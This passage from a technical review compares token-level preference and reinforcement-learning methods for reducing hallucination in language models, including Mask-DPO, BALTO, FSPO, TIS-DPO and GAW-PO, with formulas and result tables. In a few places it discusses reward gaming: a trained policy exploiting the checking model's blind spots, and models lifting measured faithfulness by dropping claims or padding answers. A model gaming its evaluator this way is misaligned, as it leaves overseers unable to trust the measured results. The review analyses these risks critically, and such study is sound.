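The source of the training answers mattered more than the mask. Gu and colleagues built pairs in two other ways and trained Llama on each set with Mask-DPO. The counts are sentences per answer on the main test, calculated from the published totals.

| Source of both answers | True sentences | False sentences | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 2.6 | 2.7 | 49.19% |
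| Llama | 3.1 | 0.9 | 77.53% |
| InternLM2-7B, another model | 2.4 | 1.7 | 59.43% |
| Llama, with the reference document for chosen answers only | 5.0 | 7.6 | 39.43% |

Training on another model's answers produced about a third of the gain that came from training on the model's own answers. The experiments on image models also found that a model's own text worked best.

The last row is more surprising, because access to the document should have made the chosen answers more accurate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the poor result. The counts show that Llama learned to write answers more than twice as long, and that most of the added sentences were false. This suggests that the document let Llama include details it didn't know, and that training then rewarded it for giving such details without the document. The mask doesn't prevent this, because those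 details were all true in the training data.

Sampling temperature, which controls how much the 32 answers vary, also had a large effect. The score was 65.3% at a temperature of 0.25 and 77.5% at the default of 0.8, probably because more varied answers give a wider gap between the best and the worst.

### More topics or more questions

The training set covered 2,682 topics with three questions each. Gu and colleagues reduced it either by dropping topics or by asking fewer questions about each.

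| Training pairs | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
| 8,046 | 77.53% | 77.53% |

Covering more topics was better for the same number of pairs, though the advantage shrank from 4.0 points to 1.5 as the set grew.

None of the training topics appeared in the test, so the model can't have learned the tested facts from its training pairs. Gu and colleagues propose that a language model stores topics in a kind of network, that it hallucinates when it confuses neighbouring topics, and that correcting one topic also helps it tell nearby topics apart. As evidence, they trained Llama on the half of the topics closest to the test topics and then on the other half. It scored 73.4% with the nearer half and 68.9% with the farther half. The difference was this large only when they measured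 closeness with Llama's internal representations. With OpenAI's text embeddings, it was 0.9 points, hardly more than the 0.6 between two random halves.

Mask-DPO also argues that training changed the model's knowledge and not just its choice of words, because the trained model stayed ahead when ANAH-v2 picked the best of many answers. But its lead narrowed from 22.9 points with one answer to 13.1 with the best of 256. A model that had learned to avoid claims it was unsure of would also do better on unfamiliar topics and keep some of its lead without knowing anything new, and the shorter biographies fit this explanation.

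### One label for the whole answer

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, used only one label per answer, factual or hallucinated. Their method, F-DPO, starts from ordinary preference pairs and swaps the two answers when people or models preferred a hallucinated one to a factual one. It then changes the loss to

L = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response − λ)),

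where λ is 100 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.1, for example, the factor that scales each update starts near 1 for these pairs instead of 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 only once the two log-ratios differ by 100. The label thus acts as a weight on the whole pair.

On held-out prompts, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers with clear factual problems was 25.8% before training, 29.0% after ordinary DPO and 15.4% after F-DPO. With swapping alone it was 26.0%, and with the λ term alone it was 23.4%. F-DPO also improved five of the six other models tested, but made Gemma-2-2B slightly worse, raising its rate from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so these results are as circular as Mask-DPO's main result. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of prompts, Llama-3-8B's rate barely changed, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

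F-DPO shows that training can reduce measured hallucination without sentence marks, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare it with Mask-DPO, so the marks may still help. They also made some of their hallucinated answers by having a model insert two or three errors into factual answers. If such an answer is paired with its original, the training signal falls mostly on the errors, as it does with RLHF-V's corrections.

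A single label for a whole answer also becomes less useful as answers get longer, because more of them contain an error and the label doesn't show whether there is one error or five. Even the ordinary DPO run in the Mask-DPO study used sentence labels to rank its answers. Finer labels may therefore help with choosing pairs as well as with masking sentences.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison, found little benefit from labelling either whole answers or sentences. It used five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although Mask-DPO was not among them. On biographies, web search supported 35.1% of the original model's claims, compared with 33.8% after FLAME, which ranks whole answers, and 34.3% after FactAlign, which adds sentence labels. Neither difference was significant. The study used small adapters and one training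 run per method, so full training might do better. In the same study, FactAlign's released model did improve on its own starting model, with supported claims per answer rising from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones falling from 14.7 to 12.0. Because supported claims rose, shorter answers alone would not explain the drop in errors.

### Detectors that mark single tokens

A sentence mask has to keep or drop a whole sentence, even if only part of it is correct. Gu and colleagues expected finer-grained labels to work better but knew of no annotator that could supply them. By 2026, several projects had built token-level or span-level detectors.

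Min and colleagues trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on their AI-marked mathematical solutions, described earlier. Each detector scores every token without writing any analysis. On one set of problems, the largest version reached a token F1 of 64.6 out of 100, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. It also left 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions unmarked. The detector's training solutions all came from GPT-4o-mini, but it also worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. On solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the F1 fell to 41.4, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it only to 42.5. The F1 was also below 50 on programming tasks until the researchers added code to the training data.

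*CORTEX* (2026) detects unsupported tokens in answers based on retrieved documents. It scores each token from the language model's internal representations, then smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label, as they do in human annotations. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) hides one span of the answer at a time and tries to recover it from the source text. If no part of the source matches with enough confidence, the span counts as hallucinated.

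With a detector like these, Mask-DPO could keep the correct part of a partly wrong sentence. But the detector would have to work on text from whichever model is being trained, and the drop on Gemini's solutions suggests it might not. Min and colleagues used their detector to choose between finished answers and to guide corrections, but not to train a model that writes answers. BALTO does train on finer judgements, using checks of individual claims as rewards.

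## BALTO: balancing penalty and reward inside one answer (2026)

Li, Guo and colleagues found in *BALTO* (2026) that when Qwen3-8B answered financial questions from supplied documents, an average of 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, with a median of 1.87%. But when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one with an error.

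BALTO stands for Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization. Like Fine-Grained RLHF, it uses marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, but the marks come from a checking model. A fixed rule converts them into a training signal for each token.

### One reward for the whole answer

BALTO adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. Instead of using a value model, GRPO has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

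A = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage.

Suppose three of eight answers are free of hallucinations and earn a reward of 1, while the other five earn 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each token in the three good answers gets +1.29 and each token in the five faulty ones gets −0.77. If a faulty answer has 300 tokens and 8 of them are wrong, 97% of its penalty falls on the other 292.

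Some of this cancels because the eight advantages add up to zero, so a true fact that appears in all eight answers is pushed up about as much as down. The cancellation is weaker for a fact that appears mainly in the more detailed answers, because those answers have more chances to contain an error. The policy can therefore learn to leave such facts out. If all eight answers are faulty, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them.

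Work on mathematics problems supports the concern about penalising whole answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, made single GRPO updates and measured the probability of the correct answers before and after. On some problems, often ones where a wrong answer was nearly right, this probability hardly rose, or even fell, much as in DPO's likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar link between this harm and the similarity of right and wrong answers for models that use search tools. Removing the penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening only the penalties on the tokens that did most to hold down the probability of the correct answers.

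### From claims to balanced advantages

In BALTO, a separate model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads the question, the document and the answer. It lists the checkable claims, compares each with the document, and copies out the smallest part that is wrong. If an answer gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, the model marks only the percentage. If it can't isolate the error, it marks the whole claim. A claim that the document doesn't mention counts as wrong, even if it is true. Software then matches the copied text to the answer's tokens.

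Asking the checking model to identify the wrong words as well as give a verdict increased checking time by only 3%, and total training time by about 1%, probably because the model has to find the error anyway to reach its verdict.

With N− wrong tokens and N+ tokens in true claims, the advantages are:

- wrong token: −1
- token in a true claim: N−/N+
- any other token: 0, including the correct words of a false claim.

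If an answer has 4 wrong tokens and 40 true ones, each true token gets 4/40 = +0.1. The wrong tokens add up to −4 and the true ones to +4, so the total is zero. The update then uses PPO's clipping and divides by the number of factual tokens, here 44.

These advantages don't depend on the other seven answers, so the model can learn from a group in which every answer is faulty. An answer without errors gets an advantage of 0 throughout, so the model isn't rewarded for adding safe facts. If an answer has errors but no true claims, only the penalties apply.

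Oddly, the rule gives true tokens a larger reward in a worse answer. With 20 wrong tokens instead of 4, the same 40 true tokens would get +0.5 each. Li and colleagues say the advantages stay between −1 and 1, but that fails when wrong tokens outnumber true ones. The zero sum also applies only to the advantages, not to the updates they produce.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how token gradients are related, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's for a given pattern of labels. A sufficient condition is that four times the average of (N−)², where N− is the number of wrong tokens, is less than the answer's length. With exactly 4 wrong tokens, the answer needs more than 64 tokens. But if exactly 2.77% of the tokens in every answer are wrong, the condition fails above about 325 tokens, because the squared term grows faster than the length. BALTO's updates may still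 vary less on longer answers, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Why the balance affects length

If training only penalises wrong tokens, the policy can avoid penalties by making fewer claims. If it also gives every true token a fixed reward, the policy can earn more by adding true but unnecessary claims. BALTO's total reward for true tokens is always N−, so adding ten safe facts to an answer only divides the same reward among more tokens.

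Two earlier methods dealt with length differently. One is RLFH, which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. The policy splits its own answer into single facts, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how useful each one is. PPO then receives a reward at the last token of each fact, positive if the fact is true and negative if it is false or unverifiable. A separate reward for useful content discourages refusals and very short answers. This reward grows with the logarithm of the amount of content, so each further fact adds less.

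Wen and colleagues also tested where to place the reward by combining the feedback into one value per sentence or per answer. The score below is the share of facts that were correct, averaged over three test sets.

| Reward placed on | Qwen2.5-7B: score | Correct facts per HotpotQA answer | Biography requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Correct facts per HotpotQA answer | Biography requests answered |
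| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.638 | 9.1 | 73% | 0.639 | 4.6 | 84% |
| Whole answer | 0.651 | 8.1 | 65% | 0.647 | 3.6 | 88% |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 7.9 | 64% | 0.669 | 5.3 | 92% |
| Single fact | 0.668 | 7.3 | 59% | 0.686 | 6.2 | 79% |

Placing rewards on smaller units raised the score for both models. But each time the units got smaller, Qwen also gave fewer correct facts and left more biography requests unanswered, so some of its gain may come from saying less. Llama gave more correct facts on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but it also answered fewer biography requests with rewards on the smallest units.

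FSPO, introduced in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), keeps the size of GRPO's advantage but can reverse its sign. Sentences that the evidence supports get a positive advantage even in a bad answer, and sentences it contradicts get a negative one even in a good answer. Neutral sentences keep the answer's original advantage. In Li and Ng's tests, FSPO worked better than adding the same fact checks to GRPO's whole-answer reward, and its answers were about as long as GRPO's.

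The next table shows each scheme applied to the answer with 4 wrong and 40 true tokens, if GRPO gives the answer an advantage of −0.77 and every scheme uses the same narrow marks.

| Scheme | Each wrong token | Each true token | Total over the 44 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | −0.77 | −0.77 | −34 |
| Penalty only | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Fixed reward of 1 | −1 | +1 | +36 |
| FSPO | −0.77 | +0.77 | +28 |
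| BALTO | −1 | +0.1 | 0 |

FSPO's large positive total suggests that it should preserve more content than BALTO but remove fewer errors.

### Results on three benchmarks

ConFiQA uses documents altered to contradict well-known facts, so the model has to follow the document instead of its memory. RAGTruth covers several kinds of task, and FinLLM-Eval contains the financial questions. In the results for Qwen3-8B below, "faithful" is the share of answers with no hallucinated claim. "Informative" is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.

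| Training | ConFiQA: faithful | Informative | RAGTruth: faithful | Informative | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | Informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.2% | – | 40.4% | – | 34.6% | – |
| DPO | 72.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% | 11.6% | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 92.8% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, share of true claims | 94.5% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
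| FSPO | 94.8% | 97.3% | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

BALTO was the most faithful on all three. FSPO was more informative than BALTO on all three but much less faithful on the two with longer answers, as expected from the totals above.

The fairest test of token placement compares BALTO with GRPO rewarded for the share of true claims, because both methods use the same checking model. BALTO led in faithfulness by 3.0 points on ConFiQA, 6.4 on RAGTruth and 0.8 on FinLLM-Eval. The published percentages for the financial questions fit a test set of 133, where 0.8 points is one answer. BALTO had a clearer lead on those questions in informativeness, at 6.8 points. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) offers cleaner evidence on placement outside hallucination. It kept the advantage for each reward the same, changed only how it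 was spread over the tokens, and got better average results with all six models on all three tasks.

The comparison with DPO is weaker evidence about placement. Li and colleagues built the DPO pairs by having the checking model correct the errors with as few changes as possible, so most of the signal should already have fallen on the errors. But DPO learned from a fixed set of answers, while the reinforcement learning methods kept sampling new ones. The correction instructions also allowed the model to delete a sentence as a last resort, which may have contributed to DPO's 11.6% for informativeness on RAGTruth.

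### Did the answers lose information?

BALTO's 57.9% on FinLLM-Eval is the share of its answers that had at least as many claims as the untrained model's answers. The other 42.1% had fewer, whether by one claim or ten, so the score doesn't measure how much information was lost. False claims count too, so an answer that only drops an error fails the test.

The untrained model scores 100% because its own answers are the reference. If it answered each question again with some randomness, its second answer would have at least as many claims as the first only a little over half the time, or more often if ties were common. A score well below 50% is therefore good evidence that a model's answers contain fewer claims, but a model could score 57.9% without any such drop.

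This affects the paper's combined measure, Q-Score, which multiplies the two percentages. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores higher than its BALTO-trained version on two of the three benchmarks, with 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. If the untrained model's informativeness were 60% instead of the automatic 100%, it would score 37.3 and 34.3, below the trained model on both. Still, the trained 4B model's informativeness on FinLLM-Eval was only 42.1%, so it probably learned to make fewer claims.

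Counting claims also doesn't show whether they are relevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to reward Llama-3.1-8B for accurate and detailed answers. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 38.3, and the share of claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 74.5%, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Many of the extra facts were general statements that did little to answer the question. Replacing the reward for detail with one for relevance and overall quality raised the win rate to 54.4%. When Amatya and colleagues reran the method with a relevance reward and a tenth of the training steps, 36% of the biographies still contained true but irrelevant claims.

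Li and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to compare BALTO's answers with those of other methods on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. With Qwen3-8B, BALTO beat FSPO and both versions of GRPO on both benchmarks. With the 4B model, the version of GRPO that used the share of true claims beat BALTO on FinLLM-Eval's financial questions, winning 57.7% of comparisons. They did not compare BALTO with the untrained model, which would have shown more directly whether training improved the answers overall.

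### Span size and wrong labels

Li and colleagues then varied the size of the marks, their accuracy and the balance. These results are for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval.

| Version | Faithful | Informative | Q-Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| No reward for true tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% | 25.3 |
| Fixed reward of 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
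| Half the balanced reward | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8 |
| Penalty on whole false claims | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of true tokens labelled wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

The penalty-only version made fewer claims, as expected, but it was also less faithful. The reward for true claims may therefore help steer the model towards content from the document. Fixed rewards preserved more claims but removed far fewer errors. A fixed reward of 1 did better than 0.3 on both measures, so the pattern isn't entirely smooth. The table has no margins of error, so small differences deserve little weight.

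Penalising whole claims lowered the score by 15 points. In the earlier example, if the 4 wrong tokens are in a 12-token claim, marking the whole claim raises N− from 4 to 12. The reward for each true token then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the total penalty and total reward both triple. The experiment therefore changed the strength of the signal as well as its location. Scaling the penalties for whole claims back to the original total would separate the two effects.

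Mislabelling true tokens did much more damage than missing wrong ones, but the two tests involved very different numbers of mistakes. In the example, missing 20% of the wrong tokens leaves less than one token unmarked. Mislabelling 20% of the true tokens adds 8 false marks to the 4 correct ones, so two-thirds of the penalty falls on true tokens. Because there are so many more true tokens than wrong ones, even a modest rate of over-marking can produce more false marks than correct ones. The result therefore doesn't show that one false mark does more harm than one missed error.

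This also helps explain why research on whole-answer rewards points to the opposite conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that wrongly accepting bad answers does more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones when the two kinds of noise weaken the signal equally. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same ordering with GRPO, where 10% wrong rejections lowered the average score from 48.4 to 47.8 and 10% wrong acceptances lowered it to 46.8. Right and wrong answers can be similarly common in such training, while wrong tokens are a small minority in BALTO's training.

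The results favour having human annotators mark as few words as possible. The long spans in the rewrite study were closer to the whole-claim version than to BALTO's marks. Projects with wide marks could have a second person or a model trim them before training, and could give doubtful words a value of 0 instead of a penalty. That would lose some signal but avoid penalising true content.

Mistakes in human marks may do a different amount of damage, because the experiment chose its mistakes at random, while annotators' mistakes are more regular. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors in whole-answer rewards mostly slow down learning. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. But if annotators habitually include the hedging words around an error, for example, the model could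 learn to stop hedging.

### Checking the labels

People checked the automatic labels on 90 samples, 30 from each benchmark. In the table, precision is the share of the model's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model found.

| Step | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
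| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five claims the model flagged was therefore a false alarm. The last row looks better partly because it covers only correctly flagged claims. Even so, the over-marking was much milder than in the noise test. If false alarms are about as long as real errors, these rates would penalise about one true token out of 40, or 2%, when there are 4 wrong tokens.

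The same checking model also produced the faithfulness scores, so training could have taught the policy to exploit its blind spots. ConFiQA gives some reason for concern. There, Li and colleagues also scored the answers by matching them against an answer key:

accuracy = (share with the document's answer − share with the real-world answer + 100) / 2.

Qwen3-4B scored 38.6 after BALTO training, which by this formula means it gave the real-world answer about 23 percentage points more often than the document's altered one. The real-world answers should conflict with the document, yet the checking model found no hallucination in 99.0% of the responses. Either the matching rule misread many answers or the checking model missed many errors. The 8B model's results are more reassuring. Its accuracy rose from 70.6 to 80.2 with BALTO, and to 74.4 with the better version of GRPO.

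## TIS-DPO, AttentionPO and GAW-PO: token weights without any marks (2024 to 2026)

BALTO needs a separate model to check every claim in an answer. Other methods calculate token weights from ordinary ranked pairs, with no marks from people or models. TIS-DPO compares the probabilities that two contrasting models give each token. AttentionPO uses the model's attention while it judges the pair. GAW-PO estimates whether penalising a token in the rejected answer would undo some of what the model learns from the chosen answer.

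These methods allow a cleaner test of weighting than most of the earlier cases because weighted and unweighted training can use the same pairs, so better data cannot explain any difference in results. The total size of the weights and the training settings can still affect the results.

### Two models trained in opposite directions

When Rafailov and colleagues planted errors in a summary, the per-token values of their DPO-trained model changed mainly at the errors. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, turned similar values into weights. They trained one copy of a model with ordinary DPO and another copy with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Call the copies π_good and π_bad. The weight of token t is

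w_t = exp(μ × clamp(log [π_good(token t) / π_bad(token t)], −0.5, 1.5)),

where μ is +1 in the chosen answer and −1 in the rejected one. The clamp moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit, so that no token gets an extreme weight. Liu and colleagues then train a fresh copy of the original model with these weights.

If π_good gives "1957" a probability of 0.05 in the rejected answer "It opened in 1957." and π_bad gives it 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is −1.39. The clamp raises this to −0.5, and the weight is e^0.5, or 1.65. If π_good gives "opened" a probability of 0.6 and π_bad gives it 0.4, its weight is 0.67. The wrong year counts about two and a half times as much as the harmless verb.

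The formula comes from importance sampling, which corrects for data drawn from the wrong distribution. In this argument's ideal dataset, every token of an answer has the same expected reward, so no token needs special treatment. The clamp limits weights to between 0.61 and 4.48 in the chosen answer and between 0.22 and 1.65 in the rejected one. As a side effect, TIS-DPO can shift the balance between encouragement and penalty, as well as which tokens receive them.

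Liu and colleagues also tried two ways to get the contrasting models that take less computation. The first fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen answers and another on the rejected ones. The second needs no extra training and gives the same model opposite instructions, such as to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. The results below are for LLaMA2-7B, trained on a public safety preference dataset. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified the answers to harmful requests, and another model scored helpfulness on ordinary ones. The last column gives GPT-4's judgments of which answer was more helpful and safe.

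| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Win rate against DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 74.4% | 7.9 | – |
| DPO for three passes over the data | 79.8% | 8.0 | – |
| TIS-DPO, opposite instructions | 75.9% | 8.0 | 49.4% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned copies | 89.6% | 7.8 | 66.7% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained copies | 96.7% | 8.0 | 79.3% |

When TIS-DPO trains two extra models, it needs about three times as much computation as DPO, so DPO with three passes is the fairer baseline. TIS-DPO still led that baseline by 17 points. The helpfulness scores barely changed, which suggests that the model did not become safer by refusing everything. The figures for opposite instructions are less certain because they match another baseline's in eight places, so one set may be a copying error.

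Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the weights, which tend to rise through long answers even though a word's position doesn't make it more important. When the researchers reduced the weights by 0.5% per token, which cuts the weight of the 200th token by 63%, the share of safe answers rose to 97.9%.

### Attention during a verdict

A language model builds its representation of each token partly from earlier tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. AttentionPO, which Huang and colleagues tested, uses the attention weights the model produces when it compares two answers.

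Before training, the model receives the question and both answers, without the recorded preference, and has to reply "A" or "B". Huang and colleagues take the attention from this one-letter verdict to every token of the answers, using the model's last layer. They then swap the order of the answers, repeat the step and average the results. Within each answer, the token weight is

w_t = N × a_t / (sum of the attention over the answer),

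where a_t is the attention on token t and N is the number of tokens. The average weight is therefore 1, as in ordinary DPO. The opening token is an exception to the formula, because language models give it a lot of attention whatever it is. It gets a weight of exactly 1, and the other tokens share the remaining N − 1.

The sentence "It opened in 1957." has five tokens. "It" gets a weight of 1, and the other four tokens share a total weight of 4. If "1957" receives 60% of the attention on those four, its weight is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

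The procedure needs only two extra forward passes per pair, which takes far less compute than training two more models. But attention doesn't show whether a token counted for or against an answer. A striking true fact in the rejected answer could get a large weight, and training would then penalise it more than ordinary DPO does.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Llama-3-8B, using benchmarks where another model judges the answers. The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

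| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct | None | 33.6% | 6.78 | 37.6% |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.8% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Base-SFT | None | 9.2% | 5.47 | 9.9% |
| Base-SFT | DPO | 22.9% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Base-SFT | AttentionPO | 21.6% | 6.52 | 49.7% |

AttentionPO was well ahead of DPO in some comparisons and slightly behind in others. With Base-SFT, its largest lead was on Arena-Hard, where its answers were 26% longer than DPO's. The extra length may have helped with the judge. With the Instruct model, its answers were only 4% longer.

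The DPO baseline is also imperfect, because Huang and colleagues took the DPO models from another team's earlier project but tuned β for their own method. They do not report a run with equal weights and the same settings, which would be ordinary DPO because AttentionPO's weights average 1.

### Gradients that conflict with the chosen answer

GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, reduces the penalty on a rejected token if its gradient points in much the same direction as the chosen answer's. The gradient of a token's log-probability is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that token more probable. Penalising the token moves them the opposite way, so when the two gradients are similar, the penalty works against learning the chosen answer.

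The score of rejected token t is

s_t = max(g_t · g_pair, g_t · g_all),

where g_t is the token's gradient, g_pair is the gradient of the chosen answer in the same pair, and g_all is the average over all chosen answers. The dot product is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. Taking the larger of the two protects a token if it supports either its own chosen answer or chosen answers in general. The comparison with the token's own pair decided the score for 79% of tokens.

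The chosen answer's gradient needs a correction first. Because nearly certain tokens have tiny gradients, a plain sum would mostly reflect the few most surprising words. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore divide each chosen token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The weight is then

w_t = σ(−s_t / the largest absolute score in the answer).

Suppose the model has only two parameters, the chosen answer's gradient is (2, 1), and the average over all chosen answers gives lower scores. In the rejected answer, the gradient is (1, 1) for "opened" and (−2, 0) for "1957".

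| Token | Dot product with the chosen answer | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| opened | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | σ(−3/4) = 0.32 |
| 1957 | 2 × (−2) + 1 × 0 = −4 | σ(4/4) = 0.73 |

This kind of conflict is plausible for a wrong year, because raising the probability of "1937" lowers that of "1957" when both could fill the same place in similar sentences.

GAW-PO keeps a weight of 1 on the chosen tokens. Its formula confines the rejected weights to between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73, a narrower range than the 0 to 1 that Dutulescu and colleagues describe. The rejected weights averaged 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on the rejected answer. The heaviest penalty on any token is at most 2.7 times the lightest.

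Calculating a separate gradient over all 7 billion parameters for each token would take too much computation. Dutulescu and colleagues attach a small adapter with about 160 million parameters and compute gradients only for the adapter's parameters. They also use a form of differentiation that gives the dot products for every token of an answer in one pass, without storing the gradients. For about 209,000 pairs this took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. Later runs on the same data can reuse the token weights, but they reflect the model as it was before training.

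### Other estimates disagree about shared words

TI-DPO (2026) also uses gradients, but only their size, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on each token. It combines this size with a bell curve over the token's position in the answer.

Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO, 2025) gives less weight to tokens that have a close match in the other answer. It compares the tokens' input vectors, which ignore context. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a wrong "2" in a calculation therefore counts as shared if a "2" appears anywhere in the chosen answer.

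OTPO, from Li and colleagues, does nearly the opposite by giving more weight to tokens with a close counterpart in the other answer, on the theory that content in both answers is more likely to address the question. It finds the counterparts with optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items that keeps the total difference between matched items as small as possible. It then gives both answers the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one.

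Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed *PORT* to limit the damage from pairs whose preference label is wrong. It compares the chosen and rejected tokens at each position by how their probabilities rank within the training batch, and reduces the weight when the rejected token ranks higher. They flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm's preference data and trained LLaMA2-7B. The win rate, as scored by a GPT judge, was 56.8% with DPO, 64.8% with the best competing method and 67.6% with PORT. However, tokens at the same position often have little to do with each other once two answers diverge. PORT's weights also stay between 1.1 and 2.0 with the published settings. A useful control would be a constant weight of 1.5 on both answers, which is ordinary DPO with a larger β.

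These methods can't all be weighting the right words. OTPO gives more weight to a phrase that appears in both answers, AAO gives it less, and GAW-PO would usually reduce its penalty in the rejected answer.

### One model on 11 benchmarks

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the same open 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, with several of these methods on the same pairs. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering, all with answers that software can check.

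| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39.86 |
| AAO | 40.52 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 |
| DPO | 41.02 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 |

TIS-DPO beat DPO by 22 percentage points in its own safety test but by only 0.3 points here, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could produce. The tasks are very different, so this doesn't contradict the safety results, but it suggests that the method's large gains don't carry over to every use.

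AAO and TI-DPO scored slightly below DPO, but both reruns were simplified. The AAO run used fixed thresholds instead of learned ones, and the TI-DPO run left out one of the original loss terms. When Huang and colleagues ran TI-DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 35.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.0% for DPO. They had changed its numerical precision and tuned its settings to reach that score.

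GAW-PO had the highest average and the best score on 8 of the 11 benchmarks. Most of its 0.97-point average lead over DPO came from gains of 4.4 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 3.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 29.8%, below both DPO (33.3%) and the untrained model (31.5%).

The training settings are another reason to treat GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead as weak evidence that the weights helped. GAW-PO used a learning rate of 0.00001, five times the 0.000002 used for most of the baselines. The learning rate scales every update, so a higher one could have improved DPO as well. In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained both GAW-PO and DPO at the higher rate and varied β. The two performed similarly at larger values of β, with a pronounced gap only at 0.01 and below.

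### Uniform and random weights

The experiment with a smaller β, 0.002 instead of 0.1, is much more informative. The gap between the two log-ratios must grow 50 times as large before the updates fade, so they stay large for much longer. At this setting, plain DPO lost almost all its ability on the benchmarks, while GAW-PO had its best result.

Dutulescu and colleagues then ran two controls that replaced the learned weights but kept the same β. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights. The other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1.

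| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 | 76.63 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 | 76.71 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 | 76.61 |
| No training | 39.86 | 68.84 | 44.40 | 67.70 |

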